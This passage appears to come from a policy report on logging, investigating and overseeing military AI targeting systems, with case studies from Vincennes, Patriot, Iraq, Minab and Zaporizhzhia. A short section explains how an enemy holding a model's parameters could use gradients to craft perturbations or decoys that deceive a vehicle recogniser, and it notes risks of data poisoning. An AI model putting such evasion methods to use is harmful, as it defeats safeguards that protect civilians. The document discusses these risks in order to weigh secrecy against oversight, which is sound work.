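An armed force investigating its own mistake may also be tempted to alter the log. Chained hashes make alterations detectable. A hash function H turns any file into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one. For each new record r_i, the logging program calculates

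h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data end to end. Each fingerprint therefore depends on all the earlier records. If someone changes the approval time in record 500, h_500 no longer matches, and neither does any later fingerprint.

Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every fingerprint from record 500 onwards. To prevent this, the system has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the unit, which takes very little data. Even then, the chain cannot show that a record was false when it was made, or that the operator looked at a second, unrecorded screen.

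Some designers want the log to include legal authority as well. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering each AI system, including autonomous weapons, under an identified legal person. A computer would check the system's actions against machine-readable legal instruments, which could include a mission plan. The resulting chain of events would show who authorised an engagement and under which instrument. This would help investigators find the responsible officer, but not work out why a classifier confused a lorry with a launcher.

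### Rules on logging

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which covers civilian systems, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and users must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not require them to keep every input or the model's parameters.

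The EU AI Act's most detailed logging requirements cover remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A targeting system that matches people against a list could keep a very similar log, but the Act does not require it to because military systems are exempt. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would also be short for investigations of attacks, since questions about a strike may arise years later.

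Engineers have few finished standards to follow. The standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025. It is unconfirmed whether they have published the final version, or whether any armed force has a binding rule on what its AI systems must log during operations. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires auditable technologies and data sources, but a system could have auditable data sources without recording what an operator saw.

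### What the Vincennes tapes showed

Investigators of the 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 had data tapes from the Vincennes's Aegis system. According to the US Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and transmitting a military identification code. The tapes showed that it had been climbing steadily since take-off and transmitting a civilian code.

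The records also helped explain the false code. One operator had left the identification equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas airport for about 90 seconds after the airliner took off, so it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The mistake about altitude happened partly because the large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read changing numbers on a smaller screen and work out the trend themselves.

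But the tapes could not show why trained crew members misread a rising number as a falling one. The inquiry had to rely on the crew's testimony, and attributed the error to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data. A better log of the displays would have narrowed the possible explanations, but it would not have recorded what anyone was thinking.

### The Patriot shootdowns

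On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered many kinds of missile. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's identification request, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

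The board concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, partly because it found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any request during the flight. A recorder on the equipment could have shown whether it had failed. Ten days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot misidentified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

Engineers could read the program in both the Aegis and Patriot cases. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) says both systems used deterministic IF-THEN code, which made their failures "retrospectively legible". The British board could compare the Tornado's track with written criteria and conclude that the criteria were too broad. If a neural network had classified the track, the log would still have shown the speed, the heading and the wrong label, but the board would have had no written criteria to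 assess.

### A strike in Iraq

Some accounts of military AI claim that the United States cannot determine whether it used AI in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), for example, attributes such a statement to the Department of War. The original statement was narrower and concerned the death of one man.

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that computer vision from Project Maven had helped identify targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car when a strike hit the car.

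When the journalists asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson for the American-led operation in Iraq replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. The second answer makes the first much weaker. If investigators cannot match a strike to a list of AI-assisted strikes, they may find no indication of AI only because nobody recorded its use.

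The statement does not prove that such records never existed. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not cover the technology used to select targets, so the investigators may never have looked for such records. Other official records of that night are also vague. According to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, officials admitted two civilian deaths in a quarterly report without stating whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria.

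A single entry in each target's file, listing the models that contributed to it, would have answered the journalists' question. By 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that took over Project Maven, had introduced something similar, a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. The notice would help investigators only if it stayed with the target's file until the strike.

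### The school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The Pentagon had not published the findings of its internal inquiry by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of what is known about AI's role in the strike therefore comes from unnamed officials.

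The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account. The site had once been part of a military compound, and American records still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Personnel entered it into Maven with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the inquiry said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir, Maven's main contractor, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

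In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had blamed people for the mistake and reported that the site had probably been on a target list that Central Command maintained over decades. The two accounts are largely compatible. People were responsible for the wrong label, while Maven reportedly used it in a recommendation and left staff with the false impression that it had been checked. It has not been established which component of Maven produced the recommendation, whether a learned model was involved, or whether people would have chosen the site without it.

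Replaying Maven's recommendation would probably not have exposed the mistake, because the software, given the same label, would presumably recommend the same site again and appear to work correctly. Investigators needed the history of the label, and part of it was in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. An analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them there. Satellite images showed that walls separated the school from the base by 2017.

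A log of the reviewers' work would matter just as much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. If the log showed which documents each reviewer opened and for how long, the inquiry could determine whether anyone had looked at a recent image.

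### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Short accounts, including Homeland Security Newswire's, report that Ukrainian commanders judged the drone autonomous because it carried a computer chip and cameras but apparently no antenna. That would be fairly weak evidence, since an antenna can be destroyed or overlooked.

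International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that missing antennas first led investigators to suspect the drone was guided by AI, and that further forensic work confirmed this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, about half a dozen drones flew together and none emitted radio traffic. Modules from this attack and from intact test drones were unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the types of object the drone was trained to attack.

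These accounts all rely on a New York Times investigation, which drew largely on Ukrainian officials and experts. Nvidia independently confirmed from photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin computers, but it could not confirm what the software did.

There is therefore good evidence that people sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software could choose the final target. The particular target is less certain. Investigators think it was probably a propane tank, because the system had been trained to recognise them, but the drone hit a building first. The press accounts mention no recording of the drone's camera images or of the object it had selected, and without one, nobody can replay its last decision.

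The case also shows why armed forces are unlikely to leave readable logs in weapons. Ukraine learned from the unencrypted files what the drones look for, and Zaporizhzhia's defenders now put plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A force could encrypt its logs so that only its own investigators can read them, but then the victims' side would learn much less.

### What a replay can explain

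Reading a log is a poor way to find the cause of an incident. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises the common practice of having a person or a language model read the records of a failed AI agent and label the step that went wrong. In one study it cites, failures to verify results appeared frequently even in successful runs. An investigator who saw such a failure before a mistaken strike might wrongly assume that it caused the strike. To test that assumption, someone has to restore the system to its state just before the failure, change only that step and run the system again.

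In simulators, researchers can already trace a failure to a specific decision. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) describes a method for finding a controller's earliest bad decision and an alternative that would have prevented the failure. The paper's simulated F-16, whose autopilot contains no AI, reached the desired altitude when the controller first used more throttle and then raised the nose gradually.

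*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes two goals in analysing a failure. Investigators need conditions sufficient to cause the failure if they want to reproduce it, and they need to know which conditions were necessary if they want to prevent it from happening again. In several simulated settings, the search for necessary conditions took 8 to 19 minutes, which is fast enough for almost any inquiry.

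Analysts cannot reset a battlefield as they can a simulator. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) says that when analysts cannot reset an agent and its surroundings, they have to predict what it would have done from the behaviour of similar agents. Without suitable similar agents, they cannot make meaningful claims about what it would have done. This is a particular problem for a self-learning weapon, because there may be no other weapon with the same experience. A language model presents a simpler problem, since its supplier may have withdrawn the version that an analyst used.

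If the log is complete, a replay can show which update led to a mistake. For example, if a vehicle recogniser made 400 updates in the field before it mistook a lorry for a launcher, investigators can show the stored picture to the model as it was after 200 updates. If the label is right, they try 300, and if it is wrong, they try 100. By halving the range each time, they can find the update at which the label changed in about nine tests, provided that it changed only once. They can then repeat the learning without that update. If the lorry now gets the right label, the mistake would not have happened without the update.

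This still does not show what the model learned from that example. It may have begun to rely on the lorry's canvas cover, its exhaust heat or the road it was on. To suggest which, investigators need the explanation methods, despite their weaknesses. When people wrote the rules, a replay also shows the reason for a decision. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling business software agents, stores the evidence and the version of the rules behind each decision, so anyone can repeat the decision and see which missing piece of evidence would have changed it.

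The armed force can still act on what the replay shows by removing the update, withdrawing every copy that contains it and finding out who allowed the system to learn from that example. But it may not do so. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) reviews eleven cyber operations and finds that investigators could usually establish fairly well who was technically responsible, but that there were almost no legal consequences, compensation or changes in governance.

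## What people outside the armed forces can be told

An armed force usually controls the log of an attack, the model, the test results and the findings of any inquiry. Outsiders learn what the force chooses to tell them, what a court or parliament can make it hand over, and what journalists or the enemy find out for themselves.

### Classification, opacity and trade secrets

*The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) describes two layers of secrecy around national security AI in the United States. The outer layer is classification, which keeps information from anyone without clearance. The inner layer is the opacity of the model, which remains even for people with clearance. Deeks is mainly concerned with the institutions that are supposed to check the executive on the public's behalf.

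Secrecy and technical opacity each make the other harder to deal with. An official with clearance can read an ordinary secret file and judge what it contains, but cannot judge a model by reading its parameters. Outside researchers, who can study an opaque civilian model by testing it, cannot test a classified one.

Patel (2025) writes in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a book review, that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data developers used to train a model. Members of Congress may not know how much autonomy a weapon had, why it failed or whether it contributed to civilian deaths. As a result, they may not know which incidents to investigate.

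Suppliers' trade secrets are a third limit, and they can keep information even from the government. Deeks warns that companies may refuse to share data or algorithms with the government, or misrepresent how reliable their systems are. A minister can declassify a ministry's report but cannot release training data that the contract leaves with the supplier. Marijan wants armed forces to demand detailed documentation from suppliers and to check their self-certification, which developers can manipulate.

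### What an enemy could do with a model

Governments have good reason to keep some of this secret. The derivatives behind a gradient heatmap also show how to deceive the model. An enemy with the parameters can calculate whether making each pixel x_i brighter would raise or lower the tank score S, and then change every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it. For a small change of size ε, the score falls by about

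ε · Σ_i |∂S/∂x_i|

Suppose a picture has 128 by 128 pixels, and changing one pixel by one step of brightness moves the score by 0.002 points on average. Changing all 16,384 pixels by one step can then lower the score by about 33 points, perhaps from 80 to 47, and a person would not notice the difference. The enemy cannot edit the pictures in a drone's camera, so it would need paint or netting to get a similar effect, which is much harder. But the calculation would help it decide where to put the netting.

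Less detailed information can also help an enemy. The instruction not to use version 8 of the vehicle recogniser at night protects civilians, but an enemy that read it would move its tanks at night. Marijan adds that disclosing how a system works may reveal ways to poison its data.

Explanations are especially sensitive because they make a system's behaviour easier to predict. Some defenders of opaque weapons argue that not producing explanations can be safer, since they might leak. They also point out that many defences against deception work only until the attacker learns about them.

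This argument goes too far. If engineers never check whether the recogniser relies on sand, the enemy may find out first by watching what the weapon attacks. Secrecy can also end when a weapon is captured, as when Ukraine read unencrypted files from Russian drones. Cryptographers assume that an enemy will learn everything about a cipher except the key, which its users can change quickly. A force cannot replace a model's parameters as quickly, because it has to retrain and test the model. It should therefore keep the parameters secret but look for weaknesses as if the enemy already had them.

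The NATO and US principles largely avoid the conflict between openness and security because they call for explainability or traceability but not for telling the public anything. A force can therefore comply entirely in secret. Operators may come to trust an opaque system without an explanation after seeing it repeatedly give the right answer. Outsiders don't have that experience, so they need some other evidence.

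### Legislators and courts

The US Congress learns about military AI mainly from auditors, inspectors general, hearings and the reports it requires by law. These sources often contain more about the Pentagon's organisation than about its systems' performance. GAO's October report, for example, dealt largely with staffing, guidance and unfinished plans. Military Times reports that at a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

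Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) describes a September hearing of a congressional human rights commission. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the commission that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the improper targeting of civilians. Legislators cannot obtain information that nobody has collected, and in May the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the department's civilian-harm programme had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee no longer met.

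Deeks wants Congress to pass a law restricting high-risk uses of AI in national security and forbidding AI in nuclear command and control. The executive would have to report on its AI systems much as it reports on covert action, and notify Congress of certain decisions, as it must when it sends troops into hostilities. A joint committee on AI would centralize this work.

Patel thinks such reporting would be an improvement, but points out that covert operations and troop deployments are distinct events, whereas targeting software may run all day. If Congress asked for every recommendation, it would receive too many to read. If it asked only about strikes in which AI had contributed to civilian deaths, the military would first have to determine which strikes those were. Congress could instead require notice of events that officials can easily identify, such as the first use of a system for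 a new purpose or the withdrawal of a faulty version. Patel also questions whether members and their staff have the expertise to judge what they receive. Deeks acknowledges that they may not be very interested, since both parties see AI as essential to competition with China.

In Britain, a House of Lords committee recommended in December 2023 that the government give Parliament more information about military AI. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI* reports that the government considered its approach already cautious. Members can also ask ministers written questions, with mixed results. UA.News' *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare* reports that defence minister Luke Pollard named two projects in one answer. DEEP THOUGHT analyses data on enemy radio and radar emissions, and ASGARD DECIDE combines intelligence, planning and target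 data for the army.

Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026) records another, more general answer. The question, asked in March, was whether the armed services could legally require AI companies to operate fully autonomous lethal operations or mass surveillance. Six weeks later, Pollard referred to "rigorous" procurement, assurance and governance processes and to the ministry's published principles. A written question can establish that a system exists and what it is for, but it is a poor way to find out how often the system makes errors.

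Courts can sometimes force a government to disclose more. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorises surveillance in secret, though it does not authorise air strikes. Deeks expects it to ask about the training data, parameters and error rates of any AI the government relies on. Patel is less sure and suggests that Congress require the government to provide this information. She also points out that Congress has made the government review the court's important opinions for release, and that the public has learned from the redacted versions how some surveillance programmes work.

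In other cases the US government can invoke the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1953 in *United States v. Reynolds*, a case brought by the widows of three civilians who died when a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed. The judges did not read the accident report before letting the Air Force withhold it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment. A judge could make the same mistake by accepting a similar claim about a targeting log without reading it, and would probably need an expert to interpret the log.

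### Allies and rivals

Allies can learn more than the public through private agreements. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), Britain signed an agreement in August that made it the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. Britain will be able to train its own military systems on Ukrainian battlefield data. Through such an agreement, an ally can learn a lot about the data without learning how its partner uses the finished models. The ally may need to know that too, because it might act on the partner's target lists or fly aircraft within range of the partner's weapons, as happened with the British Tornado.

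Rivals are much less likely to let each other examine their systems, and Marijan does not expect outside bodies to certify military AI in the near future. She recommends confidence-building measures, in which states exchange limited information to reduce suspicion. Some nuclear powers, for example, have disclosed roughly how many warheads they have. In 2015 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute proposed that states exchange their procedures for deploying weapons and describe how humans control various systems.

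States could also publish accounts of how they conduct legal weapons reviews, as Britain did in 2016. A state could go further and explain which changes to a model require a new review and what evidence its reviewers expect, without identifying any particular weapon.

States' promises about their military AI are hard to verify. Satellite images can show a missile silo but not which version of a model a drone is running. The US-led political declaration on responsible military AI, which 54 states had endorsed by January 2025, calls for methods and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit, but it does not give other states a right to see them.

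Rival states still have some reason to talk to each other about AI malfunctions. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British Foreign Office, warns that a state may be unable to tell whether its AI malfunctioned because the model was fragile or because an enemy attacked it. A mistaken accusation could make a crisis worse. RAND recommends sharing information about incidents with allies and setting up communication channels with adversaries. A state could use such a channel to deny responsibility for a malfunction without revealing anything about its models, although the other side might not believe it.

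### What Israel and Britain have disclosed

In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that AI had played a key part in identifying tens of thousands of targets in Gaza. The Conversation summarises +972's account of Lavender and a second system, "Where's Daddy?", which tracked targets so that Israeli forces could attack them in their family homes. David Kovar, a specialist with Pentagon contracts, claimed in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) that Israel "really weren't putting humans in the loop" to check whether targets were legitimate.

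Israel disputes such accounts. Marijan reports that it denies using AI to select targets without human involvement but has provided little information about how its systems work. In 2024 the Israeli military described the system that +972 had reported on as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The accounts of human involvement may not completely contradict each other, since a person could approve every target after only a brief look. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* points out that these systems count as decision support because a human technically has to approve the targets, but that there is little transparency about how people make those decisions.

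Outsiders would learn more from a few figures than from another general assurance. Israel could publish how many recommendations its analysts reviewed, how many they rejected and how long a typical review took. Human review would appear to be a real safeguard if analysts rejected 200 of every 1,000 recommendations after a median review of 40 minutes, but not if they rejected two after a median of 20 seconds. Publishing these figures would not help Hamas much in evading the system. Someone independent would need to check them against the logs.

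Britain has published its ethical principles and part of JSP 936, its main rulebook for military AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) also reports on the work of its senior officers for responsible AI. These officers must make sure people have a clear way to raise concerns, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

Outsiders have learned more from contract notices. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reports, based on one notice, that the ministry had chosen 26 companies for Asgard, a programme meant to speed up targeting. The campaign group Drone Wars UK had drawn attention to the notice. It has also compiled a dataset of British military AI programmes, which it introduces in *Killing By Code*. A contract notice shows who is building a system and for what purpose,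 but not how well it works.

Criticism of British oversight grew in 2026. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, objects to secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. War on the Rocks calls for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the armed forces introduce AI. Speed is another concern, as the UK government announced in June that a taskforce for delivering AI quickly has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls (*New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*). Parliament could usefully ask whether any of these exemptions affect the testing and record-keeping rules in JSP 936.

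The ministry says publicly that Britain does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, and that weapons which select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". In its reply to the Lords committee, the government said it would always comply with its legal obligations. The June announcement also included a promise to introduce AI safely and responsibly. These statements describe the ministry's intentions, but critics want evidence of what its systems do and whom they harm.

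### Inspection without publication

A government does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, because some information is much more useful to an enemy than the rest. For a vehicle recogniser, a reasonable division might be:

| Information | What outsiders could judge | What an enemy could gain | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and review procedures | Who is responsible and what they must check | Very little | Everyone |
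| Overall rate of mistaking civilian vehicles for tanks | Risk to civilians in test conditions | Little | Everyone |
| Errors for each object and condition | Whether the system suits a particular place | Which decoys to build and when to move | Closed committees, inspectors, close allies |
| Training data | Which cases are missing | Ideas for new disguises | Inspectors, some allies |
| Parameters | Behaviour on any picture they choose | A way to calculate disguises | Inspectors, on the force's own computers |

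Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about intended uses, which belong near the top of the table. The military would tell the public why it uses AI in decisions, how it keeps that use lawful and how it trains people to avoid automation bias. Patel warns that such statements could be boilerplate. She suggests publishing unclassified summaries of agencies' inventories of high-impact AI, which a presidential memorandum required in October 2024. Whether agencies still compile these inventories is unconfirmed.

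For the more sensitive information, Deeks suggests an expert board modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch whose members can see classified material. Such a board needs protection from the executive it inspects. In January 2025 President Trump removed the existing board's Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

Inspectors could produce useful public evidence without revealing secrets. They could bring 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles that the developers had never seen, run the model on them using the force's computers, and publish only the number of mistakes. The force could also publish the fingerprint of the parameter file, which can't be used to recover the parameters but would let the inspectors check after an incident whether the weapon had used the version they tested.

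A retrained model would have a new fingerprint, so anyone could see that inspectors had not yet examined it. If a system learned in the field, its parameters would stop matching the published fingerprint after the first update. Inspectors could then examine only the starting version and the limits on what it could learn.

Legislators could question the inspectors in a closed hearing about weaknesses that would be dangerous to publish. But members who heard something alarming could not tell voters what it was. Even a short published summary would at least let the public know whether the inspectors were satisfied.

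### What a harmed civilian could use

Suppose the driver of the relief lorry died in the strike, and the armed force sends his family an explanation of the model's output: location contributed 35 points, shape 25 and heat 20. Even if the explanation is faithful, they cannot learn from it whether anyone checked the lorry before approving the strike. Learning that an officer approved the strike after 3.8 seconds without opening another source would mean more to them.

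The family first needs to know which state carried out the attack. They then need an account of the decision, including what the force thought it was attacking, what information it used, what precautions it took and what went wrong. The force can give most of this account without revealing how the model works.

The explanation could still help the family's lawyer, whom IEEE 7001 treats as a separate audience from the public. If location contributed most to the score, the lawyer could ask how old the record of the launch site was and whether the force knew that aid convoys used the road.

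The families in Minab have received less than this from the United States. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) cites legal scholars who wrote that the United States had neither acknowledged the strike on the school nor credibly shown that someone else was responsible. The UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime. The families learned about the outdated label from press reports, not from an official account. In the Iraqi case, the American-led operation could not say whether AI had assisted the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

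An investigation can also protect other people if the force records civilian harm. One mistaken strike on a lorry may look like bad luck, but if records show eight, all involving the same version of a model, investigators have good reason to suspect a fault and withdraw that version. Overton's criticism therefore matters for AI, even though it concerns an ordinary kind of record.

Redress is difficult to obtain whether or not AI was involved. The US Foreign Claims Act, which compensates foreigners for some harm caused by American forces, excludes harm from combat. The Pentagon can make voluntary condolence payments without accepting liability. It could pay as soon as it confirmed a death, since payment does not depend on knowing why a model made a mistake.

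Some families have turned to the courts of an American ally. The legal charity Reprieve told the British Parliament that in one year it had taken legal action on behalf of 66 people killed in covert American drone strikes. Yemeni relatives of people killed in such strikes sued Germany over the role of the American air base at Ramstein, and a German court ruled partly in their favour in 2019. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected their complaint in July 2025.

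People wrongly ranked as militants by a system like Lavender may, if they are still alive, need a correction more than compensation. They cannot challenge the ranking, because no armed force will tell suspected enemies that it is watching them. An inspector with security clearance could examine a sample of rankings on behalf of the people ranked and order the force to correct mistakes, but only if the law gave the inspector that power.
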